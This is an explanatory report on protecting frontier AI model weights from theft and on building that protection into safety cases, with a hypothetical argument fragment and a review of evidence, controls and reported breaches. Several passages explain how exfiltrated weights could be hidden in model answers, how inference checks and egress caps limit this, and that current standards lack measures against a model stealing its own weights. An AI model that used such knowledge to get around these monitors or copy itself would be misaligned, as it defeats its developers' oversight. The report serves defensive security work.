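New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's security with its safety claims, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

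Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If auditors only check that a company follows its own framework, the company could pass with weight security that is too weak for its safety argument. Anthropic already commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good enough.

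### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out the AI Act's requirements for the companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. METR's (2025) example framework for developers also quotes a commitment to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice.

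OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Code, as a public summary of how it manages risks and ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection" for covered models. The framework cites certification under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, along with independent audits and attempts by testers to break in. Certification is useful evidence that the company manages its security in an organised way, but it does not show that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal the weights.

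The European Commission can check more than the public summary. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of the companies or governments clearly requires a developer to show that its security is strong enough for its own safety argument. Anthropic comes closest among the companies. The argument it recommends covers both use of the product and theft of the weights, and in its periodic risk reports it must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company meets the recommended standard. Anthropic has therefore committed to publicly addressing the shortfall if a model crosses the higher biological threshold and the company doesn't meet SL4. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly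 capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it.

Among the rules, the EU's approach is the most useful to a reviewer. OpenAI's framework for meeting it has the company document why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification might fail. Theft of the weights is such a condition for any justification that relies on filters or restricted access. For models under the AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update its report to regulators if it has reason to believe something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. It does not mention stolen weights, but a regulator could reasonably ask why the justification would still hold if the weights were stolen.

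## Stating weight security in the safety case

A developer can prepare for that question by including weight security in the safety case as an assumption, a sub-claim with its own evidence, or a reference to a separate security case. All three make it clear that the safety case depends on weight security, but they differ in who has to show that the weights are secure and who can check this.

### The notation

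Safety engineers often draw an argument as a diagram so that readers can see what supports each claim. One common system is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines GSN's six basic elements. The table applies them to the factory robot arm that works behind a fence.

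| Element | Shape | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The arm will not injure anyone |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue over every way a person could get within reach |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Gate-switch test records |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The setting, or the meaning of a term | This arm, behind this fence |
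| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement offered without evidence | Nobody climbs the fence |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author chose a claim or approach | The industry standard accepts fences |

Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. A solution is only a reference to evidence, not a claim, so "Gate-switch test records" is a solution, while "the gate switch is reliable" is a goal that needs support.

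Goemans and colleagues' template for cyber risks uses a simpler notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, in which an assumption behind a step in the argument appears as a side-claim. Their diagrams also include defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false. In GSN, a defeater appears as a dashed arrow pointing at whatever it challenges, and a cross through an element means that element has been defeated.

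### Weight security as an assumption

Balesni and colleagues treat secure weights as an assumption of control arguments. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the assumption "No unauthorised party obtains the weights" would appear in an oval next to the top goal.

A safety case can specify when an assumption stops applying. Buhl and colleagues list assumptions under a safety case's scope, the conditions in which the case holds. In their sketch, the developer allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and has to prepare a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. An assumption that the weights are secure could similarly lapse when the developer copies them to a new data centre.

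This option keeps the safety case short, and the security team doesn't have to reveal its defences. Experts in biology or model testing also don't have to judge firewalls. The approach has a precedent in defence. When connected systems have separate safety cases, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests documenting how they interact, for example by stating an assumption about the other system.

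The main objection to treating weight security as an assumption is that SCSC defines an assumption as "intentionally unsubstantiated". That is acceptable for something nobody seriously doubts, but weight theft is one of the more likely ways for a deployment-specific argument to fail. If weight security is left as an assumption, reviewers may spend months examining the filters without ever checking whether the weights are secure.

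A developer could reply that "the model is safe as long as its weights are secure" is an honest conclusion, and that it may be true even if the security is poor. This is fair if the people approving the model see the condition and have other evidence that it holds. If they see only "the model is safe", they are relying on a claim the argument doesn't establish.

### Weight security as a sub-claim

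Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines a safety case for models with dangerous abilities and includes security against weight theft as a component. Weight security then becomes a goal under the same top goal as the filters and, like them, needs evidence.

Having to provide evidence tends to expose gaps. A security team may believe the weights are safe, then find that its last test covered the customer-facing servers but not the research cluster. Stating weight security as a sub-claim also shows how much doubt remains. If the evidence supports only a 90% chance that the weights will stay secure, the developer has to weaken the top claim or improve security.

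One objection is that a detailed argument could help a thief. But a solution in GSN needs only the name of a document and perhaps its location, so the safety case can cite a test report that only approved reviewers may read. If the reviewers lack security expertise, the developer can add a security specialist to the review.

Weight security can change whenever the company hires administrators or adds a supplier, while results about the model's capabilities may hold for months. If one document covers both, a small change to the network could require people to review and approve the whole safety case again.

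A sub-claim also needs an argument that connects it to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting its claim about novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument. The same gap could easily appear in a claim about weight security. A penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in, doesn't by itself show that "the weights are secure". The developer still has to explain why the test covered the right systems and why the testers were as capable as the attackers in the claim.

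### A separate security case

Engineers often divide a large safety argument into modules. In GSN, each module has an interface that lists the goals it supports, the context and assumptions behind them, and any goals that need support from elsewhere. A safety case can then include an "away goal", which repeats a goal from the security case word for word. This lets readers see the claim and its conditions without seeing the company's defences.

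The security case must guarantee at least as much about the weights as the safety case assumes. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes each module by its assumptions and by what it guarantees if they hold. Let A be what the safety case assumes about the weights, and G what the security case guarantees. The guarantee is sufficient if G ⊑ A ("G refines A"), which here means that A is true whenever G is true.

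Suppose A is "no attacker up to OC3 obtains any file on the list before 30 June", and G is "no attacker up to OC3 obtains the weights on the customer servers before 30 June". If a criminal group copies a variant from the research cluster, G is still true but A is false. G therefore does not refine A, no matter how good the security on the customer servers is.

SCSC gives a simpler example, in which one module needs a claim to hold seven days a week but the other supports it only from Monday to Friday. To catch such mismatches, the standard recommends a contract between modules, which can be as simple as a table. The people writing the contract match the goals, compare the context, confirm that every cross-reference exists and check that the support is sufficient. For weight security, they would compare the lists of files, the attackers, the dates and the meaning of "theft". For example, a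 security team may not count a leak by a partner as theft, although the leak would damage the safety case just as much.

When the security case is separate from the safety case, specialists can review the part they understand, and the security team can update its case without revisiting the tests of the filters. One security case can also support several safety cases, such as one for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks.

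The main danger is that each team will assume the other has covered something, such as the copy of the weights held by an outside evaluator. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to combine them. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) provides a framework for a joint argument because there was little guidance on how to structure one. A contract reduces the danger if one named person is responsible for it and at least one reviewer reads both cases. Otherwise, the away goal may point to a security case that is weak or unfinished.

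A separate security case is probably best for a developer with several dangerous models, because the models are likely to share data centres and staff. A sub-claim is simpler for a company with only one such model. A bare assumption makes sense in an early draft, or in a case by an outside evaluator who cannot inspect the developer's security.

### What carries over from older industries

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Britain's railways adopted them after the King's Cross station fire of 1987 and the Clapham Junction train collision of 1988. None of these events was an attack, and safety and security long remained separate disciplines.

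*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argued that this separation was no longer workable because safety systems increasingly used ordinary hardware and software and often lacked their supposed isolation from outside networks. Guidance from NPSA, the UK's protective security agency, also titled *Security-informed safety*, now calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security.

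Bloomfield and colleagues showed what this means for a device such as a medical infusion pump. They started with a claim that the device works properly, then split it into claims about the present and the future. Adding security changed several parts of the argument:

- The description of the setting had to include the attackers, their resources and any outside defences that the case relied on.
- The claim about the future had to allow for stronger attackers and weakening defences, which could shorten the time the device stayed in service.
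- The claim that customers received the same device that the evaluators had tested became especially important, because someone could tamper with it on the way.

All of this applies to AI models. The last point corresponds to checking that the model in service is the one the developer tested.

Rail offers a precedent for sharing the work and for keeping some of it secret. NPSA also hosts a code of practice for the rail industry, mainly for people with a safety background who need to know how security affects their work. Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues assessed cyber risks to ERTMS, a European system for managing trains, and published their method but not their detailed results. The car industry has separate standards for safety and security. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), ISO 21434 requires arguments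 about cybersecurity, while manufacturers use safety cases to show that they meet ISO 26262.

### What an adversary changes

Past failure rates are less useful for predicting theft than for predicting mechanical faults. If 1,000 valves of one type have run for ten years and five have failed, an engineer can reasonably forecast next year's failures if conditions stay the same. Ten years without a theft is much weaker evidence about the next year, because thieves choose when and where to attack and may have ignored the company until it trained a model worth stealing. Balesni and colleagues expect capable institutions to become more interested in AI systems as the systems improve, so the same defences may face much stronger attacks after the next training run. A server can also become insecure without any physical wear, when someone discovers a flaw in its software.

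Attackers also make it risky to multiply the failure probabilities of safety barriers. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both should fail only once in a million demands. But an attacker with an administrator's password could switch off both. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security concerns are likely to undermine the independence of safety barriers.

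Secrecy matters more for AI models than for most machines. Bloomfield and colleagues considered a system's integrity and availability already part of an ordinary safety case, but thought confidentiality needed more attention. They worried that attackers might want valuable information, such as control algorithms, or might use product details to plan another attack. Someone who steals a dangerous model's weights can run the model, whereas stealing a pump's design does not make the pumps in a hospital any less safe.

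### A sample fragment

The following example is for Model A, a hypothetical assistant that its developer offers to the public with filters. Tests could not rule out that the unfiltered model would help a small group make a known biological weapon. The names, dates and numbers are invented. "Such an attack" means the one described in G1.

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Top goal | Developing and serving Model A until 30 June 2027 adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the probability that an individual or small group kills at least 1,000 people in a biological attack. This excludes attacks that follow a theft by an OC4 or OC5 attacker. |
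| C1 | Context | The public service, with version 6 of the filters, monitoring and account bans |
| C2 | Context | List W of 1 December 2026: the finished weights, four late checkpoints, the copy from before safety training, the variant with reduced refusals and the 4-bit copy, at two company sites and one cloud supplier |
| A1 | Assumption | An OC4 or OC5 attacker who steals the weights will keep them from individuals and small groups until open-weight models offer the same help |
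| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately over misuse of the service and misuse of stolen or leaked weights |
| G2 | Goal, undeveloped | Misuse of the service adds at most 5 in 10,000 to the probability of such an attack |
| G3 | Goal | The probability is at most 2% that anyone in OC1 to OC3, including staff of the developer or its supplier, steals or leaks a usable copy of any file on list W between 3 August 2026 and 30 June 2027 |
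| G4 | Goal, undeveloped | If this happens, the probability that it leads to such an attack at any later date is at most 2% |
| S2 | Strategy | Argue that list W is complete, then over outsiders and insiders at each site |
| G3.1 | Goal | List W includes every usable copy. Solution: storage search report, 1 December 2026 |
| G3.2 | Goal | Outsiders up to OC3 could not copy a listed file during a realistic test. Solution: penetration test report for all three sites, November 2026 |
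| G3.3 | Goal | No employee of the developer or supplier can copy a listed file alone. Solutions: permission review, 4 December 2026; supplier audit, October 2026 |
| G3.4 | Goal | The remaining ways to steal or leak a file have a combined probability of at most 2%. Solution: theft estimate, 7 December 2026 |
| D1 | Defeater of C2 | Someone has made a copy that is not on the list |
| D2 | Defeater of the step from G3.2 to G3 | Criminals may have better AI tools in 2027 than the testers had in November |
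| D3 | Defeater of G3 | Someone may have copied a checkpoint in August, before the supplier kept full logs |
| C3 | Context | G3 expires on 30 June 2027. It expires earlier if the developer adds a site or supplier, if a new AI model does clearly better in hacking tests, or if anyone suspects a theft |

A 2% chance of theft or leak multiplied by a 2% chance of an attack afterwards is 4 in 10,000. Adding 5 in 10,000 for misuse of the service gives 9 in 10,000, slightly below the limit of 10 in 10,000 in G1.

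G3 starts on 3 August 2026 because the developer in this example saved the first listed checkpoint that day. Starting with the public release would leave out the months when the weights existed before the service launched. Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that safety cases for frontier AI pay too little attention to what happens before deployment. G4 has no end date because a thief could keep the weights after the safety case expires.

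The assumption about states appears in both A1 and the exclusion in G1, so someone who reads only the conclusion will know that the 1 in 1,000 figure doesn't include theft by a state. The developer should also include a justification explaining why it believes A1. If a reviewer rejects that justification, the developer has to extend G3 to OC4 and OC5 attackers, and the evidence listed here would not be enough to support the extended claim.

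The developer can partly answer D1 by repeating the storage search every week and blocking transfers of very large files to unlisted machines, though the search could still miss a disconnected drive. To address D2, it can repeat the penetration test whenever a much stronger hacking model appears. The November report may be accurate and still be weak evidence about an attack in May, so D2 disputes the inference from the report to the claim, not the report itself.

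The developer can't fully answer D3, because nobody can now create the missing August logs. The developer has to include the resulting uncertainty in the 2% estimate. If this raises the estimate to 4%, the total becomes 13 in 10,000 and G1 fails. The developer would then need stronger evidence elsewhere or a weaker top claim.

### Common faults and how to find them

SCSC describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology" to work out what an argument is. They may need to do the same when a safety case never mentions weight security. A reviewer can find this omission by starting with each claim about filters, monitoring or vetted users, and following the argument upwards to see whether another claim or assumption covers weight security.

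The example by Clymer and colleagues hints at the premise only in the statement that no outsider seems motivated and capable of removing the safeguards. They label this statement evidence, but it could not be a solution in GSN because it doesn't refer to a document, test or record. It is a claim, and a reviewer should ask what supports it.

Sometimes a developer excludes some attackers in an appendix but not in the top claim. The top claim may be that the model is safe from "malicious actors", while a definition 40 pages later leaves out states and senior engineers. SCSC warns of a similar problem with the word "software", which may mean all of a system's software at the top of an argument and only its applications lower down. The reviewer can copy every exclusion into the top claim and ask whether the decision-maker would still approve the model.

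A claim such as "the company meets SL3" is incomplete without the date of the assessment and the systems it covered. The reviewer also needs to know what has changed since then. SCSC gives the example of using tests of an old version of a program to support a claim about a new one. SCSC also recommends defining words such as "appropriate" and "effective" in terms that someone can verify. A company could define "appropriate security" to mean that no single employee can copy a listed file, which a tester can try to disprove.

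Some evidence has to stay inside the company because publishing it could help an attacker, and this makes it harder to judge. The reviewer should ask who outside the security team has read it, what they were allowed to inspect and whether they could report a bad result. A short signed statement from an independent specialist would answer much of this without revealing the defences. If no independent person has seen the evidence, outsiders should treat the claim as an assumption, even if the diagram shows it as a goal supported by solutions.

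## Gathering evidence that the weights are secure

A specialist who tried to steal the weights and failed knows much more about their security than one who only read the company's policies. The table ranks seven common kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about security against a capable attacker targeting one company. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how well any of this evidence predicts theft.

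| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red team with the goal of copying a listed file | Whether skilled people with a known budget could do it | Attackers with more time, money or better tools |
| 2 | Outside assessment with full access | Whether the defences exist and cover every copy | Flaws the assessors didn't know to look for |
| 3 | Hardware-based proof of what is running | That a chip is genuine and started with approved software | Staff, buildings and copies on other machines |
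| 4 | Ordinary penetration test | Whether testers found a way into certain systems | Every system and method outside the test |
| 5 | Incident history | That a defence has failed, if there was an incident | Almost everything, if there was none |
| 6 | Certification (SOC 2, ISO 27001) | That the company manages security in an orderly way | Whether a determined thief would succeed |
| 7 | List of controls | What the company intends to do | Whether it does it, and whether it works |

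### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A company may write that every administrator logs in with a hardware key when one old account still accepts a password. A list of controls, such as the ten-item list Anthropic has published, is still useful because a reviewer can pick any item and ask for the test that supports it.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls that protect a company's systems and its customers' data, either on a single date (Type 1) or over a period of months (Type 2). An ISO 27001 audit checks, for example, whether the company reviews its security risks and corrects faults. For both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the company decides which systems the auditor examines, so a reviewer should first check whether they include the research cluster. The auditors don't try to steal anything, so certification is evidence of little more than routine care,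 such as closing the accounts of people who leave.

A penetration test usually looks for flaws in an agreed set of systems. A red team pursues a goal, such as copying a harmless dummy file stored beside the weights under the same permissions, and can combine methods as a real thief would. Its effort should be similar to that of the attackers in the safety case. The ten professionals in an OC3 operation would put in about 130 weeks of work over three months. Two testers hired for two weeks put in only four, so if they fail, the developer has learned little about whether the weights would withstand an OC3 operation.

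No company can hire the equivalent of an OC5 operation, with 1,000 people and $1 billion, so a red team can show that defences are too weak to stop the most capable states but not that they are strong enough. There is no agreed way to run these tests even for less capable attackers. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective project in AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias.

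Test results also go out of date faster than they used to. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had said, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), that the model needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. The NSA declined to comment. People had presumably tested those systems before, so a developer should run its own tests with the best hacking model it can get and name the model in the report.

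Attackers have such tools too. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies using Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks. The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

A break-in proves that at least one defence failed, but a clean record is only weak evidence that the weights are secure. A reviewer should also ask about break-ins that didn't reach the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. The incident didn't involve weights, but messages between engineers can help a thief plan to steal them.

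### What the main controls do

Keeping few copies of the weights reduces the number of places that need strong protection. A company that cuts its storage sites from twelve to three can afford better guards, logs and tests at each one. It can support the claim that few copies exist by comparing the results of a recent search of its storage with the list of files in the safety case.

Two-person approval means that nobody can copy or move the weights alone. It protects against a dishonest employee and against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, requires two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive models. It calls for software to enforce the rule, for example by splitting an encryption key between two people. A tester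 can check the enforcement by asking a single administrator to try to copy a dummy file.

The term "hardware key" covers two kinds of physical device that keep a secret inside them. One is a small token that staff plug in or tap to log in, so a stolen password is not enough to get into an account. The other is a chip that stores encryption keys and uses them without revealing them to the rest of the machine. The evidence is a list of every account and storage system that works without a hardware key, and ideally that list is empty.

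An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an outsider can't reach it remotely. Thiergart and colleagues propose an outer isolated network where researchers work, and inside it "Weight Enclaves" that contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Staff can't write and run programs there interactively. A network diagram is weak evidence of isolation because it shows how the network was designed. An inspector who traces the cables can find a connection that somebody added later.

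Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Encrypted computation, usually called confidential computing, keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip that the rest of the server can't read. This means an administrator who controls the server doesn't automatically control the weights, which is particularly useful when the server belongs to a cloud company.

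The same hardware can produce evidence through remote attestation. When the chip starts, it records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer checks the signature and sends the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is on the approved list. Unlike an audit, this check can run every time a machine starts.

Attestation still provides only limited evidence of security. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the server's main processor, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attack. They also want proof that approved operations can't be combined to leak data, which current products don't provide. Attestation is therefore good evidence that the weights are secure against a cloud technician working remotely. It doesn't settle whether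 they are secure in the case Oliver Habryka raised about Anthropic, in which a cloud company's leaders order a theft and have unsupervised physical access to the machines.

Evidence about encryption should also be dated, because a method that is secure now may later be broken. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A safety case that relies on encryption should name the method and recognize that an adversary who obtains an encrypted copy of the weights may later be able to decrypt it.

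### How long an egress limit delays a thief

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It is the easiest control to put into numbers:

days to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ daily cap

Stealing 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) of weights would take 100 days if outbound data were capped at 20 gigabytes a day. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would take 25 days. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap so that it limits the loss even if every alarm fails.

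The 100 days count as evidence only under several conditions:

- The cap covers every connection out of the network, including those for backups and maintenance, and the company separately controls drives that people carry out.
- No administrator can raise the cap alone.
- The calculation uses the smallest usable copy on the list.
- It adds up all the sites that hold a copy. Model A, the hypothetical assistant, is stored at three sites. If each had its own cap of 20 gigabytes a day, the combined cap would be 60, and the times would fall to about 33 days and eight days.
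- Either somebody would notice and stop the transfer within that time, or the delay is longer than the period the safety case covers.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The claim about theft of Model A covers 331 days, from 3 August 2026 to 30 June 2027. If its compressed copy were 500 gigabytes, the combined cap would have to be at most about 1.5 gigabytes a day for the delay alone to last that long. With a higher cap, the argument also depends on detection, which needs its own evidence.

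Such low caps are hard to combine with a popular public service. At roughly four bytes per token, 20 gigabytes is about five billion tokens. That is plenty for a research team, but a service with 100 million daily users would have only 50 tokens per user. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out, and say a developer needs other controls where this isn't true. They don't specify a size for the cap.

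### Limiting what leaves in the model's answers

A cap counts bytes but doesn't check what they contain, so a compromised server could in principle hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, which have to leave the network. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed checking answers on a trusted machine in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*. Language models choose their words partly at random, and different chips give slightly different results, so two runs won't always match even without tampering. The researchers measured how much variation is normal and flagged answers that fell outside it. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method slowed theft through the answers more than 200-fold, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

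If answers were the only traffic out of the network, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the 100 days to about 55 years and the 25 days to nearly 14 years. A safety case could use a figure like this if the developer repeated the measurement on its own model and showed that the thief did not also control the checking machine. The largest model in the study was much smaller than a frontier model.

Thiergart and colleagues (2026 draft) recommend processing answers inside the enclave so that less has to leave. For example, a developer can remove the model's written reasoning, combine many results into one, or send out only a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside carry it out. They recommend this to save capacity under the cap, but removing the reasoning may also hinder distillation. According to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI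 Capabilities*, distillers try to capture a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Neither the cap nor the check on answers stops distillation, because the imitator collects genuine answers.

### The SL5 Standard for AI Security

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. It wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though the group says acknowledging contributors doesn't imply their endorsement.

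Version 0.1, dated March 2026, adds 43 controls in ten families to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The draft covers only the measures that companies must begin years in advance.

| Area | Examples | Why it needs an early start |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielded rooms, normally without windows, and double-door entrances | Shielding has to be part of the construction |
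| Chips | Memory that the rest of the server cannot read, and resistance to tampering | The maker must include these features before it finalises the design |
| Networks | No outside connections, and encryption devices from two suppliers between sites | The layout decides where and how a company can train models |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, and two people from the top level present in secure rooms | Vetting and monitoring need a permanent organisation |
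| Suppliers | Inspection of parts for tampering and counterfeits | The requirements have to be in the contracts |

Chips are probably the tightest constraint. A company can pay builders to work faster, but it can't add a security feature to an existing chip. If it wants suitable chips in 2029, it has to persuade a manufacturer to include the features it needs while the design can still change. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such chips will be available in time.

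They mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research. At that stage, they argue, more of a model's value comes from its use inside the company than from serving customers, which makes an isolated network more practical. Isolation could still be a serious burden, because any data above an enclave's egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which may rule out training one model across several sites.

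Meeting all 43 controls would not show that a company had reached SL5. The complete standard will add most of the requirements of existing high-security systems, and the draft has no measures specific to a model that tries to steal its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to guard against a state without the government's help. The evidence would be weaker still because the company's own security officers would certify its buildings. The draft raises the question of whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and a reviewer should want an outsider to confirm the certification.

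### The break-in at OpenAI

In September 2026 the security firm Hacktron revealed that it had broken into OpenAI on 25 July with the help of Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes the intruders as three researchers from a small firm in India. Hacktron combined two critical flaws to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to its statement in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). It also reached an internal code repository before reporting the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

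The break-in doesn't show that Hacktron could have stolen a model, because staff ChatGPT accounts and a code repository wouldn't normally contain a frontier model's weights. But the first steps took little effort. Le Monde Informatique's *Les chercheurs de Hacktron AI ont utilisé Claude pour pirater OpenAI* reports that they took under 72 hours and that OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. Three people working for three days is closer to RAND's OC2 than to OC3.

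A safety case for an OpenAI model should therefore assume that an OC3 attacker can get into some staff accounts and read some internal code. The useful evidence is about what the attacker could do next, such as whether a stolen account can reach the servers that hold the weights and whether one account is enough to copy them. OpenAI could test this by giving a red team an ordinary employee's login at the start, so the testers spend their time on the inner defences.

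### Reported security levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's account, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

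Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This objection is serious because an assessor without access has to rely on published policies, interviews and known incidents. They could miss good defences that the company keeps secret, but also a forgotten copy or a badly configured server, so the true level of security might be higher or lower than the assessed level.

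The objection matters little for a safety case that has to rule out theft by states. Faisal reports that Anthropic's August risk report puts sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, outside the scope of its current safeguards, and says no frontier developer is secure against such attackers. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that the company isn't secure against the strongest attackers.

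For a safety case about criminals and ordinary insiders, the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 could decide whether the argument works, depending on what is missing. If the company lacks a second independent layer of security, it may be vulnerable to outsiders. If its insider-threat programme is incomplete, the claim that no employee acting alone can copy the weights is in doubt. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, but a single rating for a whole company doesn't show which protections are missing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies, not their models. OpenAI may well guard Astra better than an older model, so a safety case needs a rating for the systems that hold the files it lists.

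Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that both companies are trying to improve their security by recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Hiring shows effort, but not what the defences can now withstand. Rosen's recommendations go further and resemble parts of the SL5 draft. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict staff access, all of which could slow their work on new models. She also wants the government to share classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the law should require it.

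Anthropic could answer the doubts about its rating by giving an independent assessor full access and publishing the resulting level, the date and the systems examined. Those details would be of little use to someone trying to steal the weights. Until then, an outside reviewer can reasonably treat SL3 as roughly right for both developers, though neither has demonstrated it.

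## Estimating the probability of theft

A reviewer couldn't determine how likely a theft is from even a well-supported SL3 rating, and some safety cases need that probability. In the Model A example, the developer claims that it is at most 2% and cites a theft estimate as evidence. Any such estimate will involve a good deal of judgement.

### Defining the quantity

The useful quantity for a safety case is the probability that a named class of attacker obtains a named file within a stated period. The claim about Model A specifies all three. Without these details, two people who agree completely about a company's security can give very different estimates.

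Suppose each of four companies has a 3% chance per year of having its best model stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft within five years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Someone who mistakes this for one company's risk in one year will overestimate that risk about 15-fold.

Public forecasting questions are often this broad. *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers any theft or leak before 2030. Leaking a small speech-transcription model would apparently count as a "yes".

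The Manifold question *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...* is much more precise. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet mostly play money, so the price of a bet works as a probability. The thief must be a sophisticated Russian group, and the victim a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The stolen file must be a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a checkpoint at least 70% of the way there. The deadline is the start of 2030. A "yes" also requires a government or another credible source to blame Russia publicly, so the price reflects the probability that a theft both happens and is publicly blamed on Russia.

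### Counting past cases

There are almost no publicly known thefts of frontier weights, apart from the leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model, so counting thefts gives an upper limit on the probability rather than an estimate. Suppose five similar companies have each guarded a frontier model for six years, a total of 30 company-years, with no known theft. If the probability of theft is p per company per year, the chance of no thefts in that time is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of company-years, which gives 10%.

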